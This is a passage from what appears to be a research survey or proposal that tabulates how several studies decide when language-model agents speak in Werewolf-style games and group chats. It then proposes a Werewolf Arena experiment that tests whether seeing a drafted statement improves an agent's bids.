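| Design | Who decides | Basis for the decision | Cost of speaking | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf Arena | The program picks the highest bidder | A bid from 0 to 4 | None to the bidder, but the group shares eight turns | Wins, bids, turns and synthetic votes |
| Eckhaus and colleagues | Each agent, at any time | The chat and the agent's share of messages | No fixed limit, but a typing delay | Timing, message length, wins and whether people spotted the agent |
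| Liu and colleagues | Each agent, after a message or pause | A score for each idea and whose turn it is | No fixed limit | Ratings of casual chats |
| *Beyond What to Say* | Each agent, after a message or pause | A score for each idea, including its value and risk in the game | One of four daily statements in the contest | Ratings of Werewolf dialogue |
| AIWolfDial, Anytime Utterance Track | Each agent, at any time | Whatever method its developers choose | One of four daily statements | Wins and ratings by human judges and a language model |
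| Yang and colleagues | The program picks the shortest estimated delay | Private records of opinion and social pressure | None | Links between private records and speech |
| Nama and colleagues | The trained model, after each message | The last eight messages | None in conversation, but penalties in training | Missed and correct contributions |

None of these studies compares its method with bidding in the same game, so they don't show which method would help a team win. Werewolf Arena would be a convenient place to test whether players make better decisions when they know what they would say. Before each turn, every player would draft a statement and make a bid, but the model would see its draft when bidding in only half the games. The highest bidder would publish its draft in both cases, so only the information behind the bids would differ. With seven survivors, a day's debate would take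 112 requests, and researchers would also have a record of the unpublished statements.
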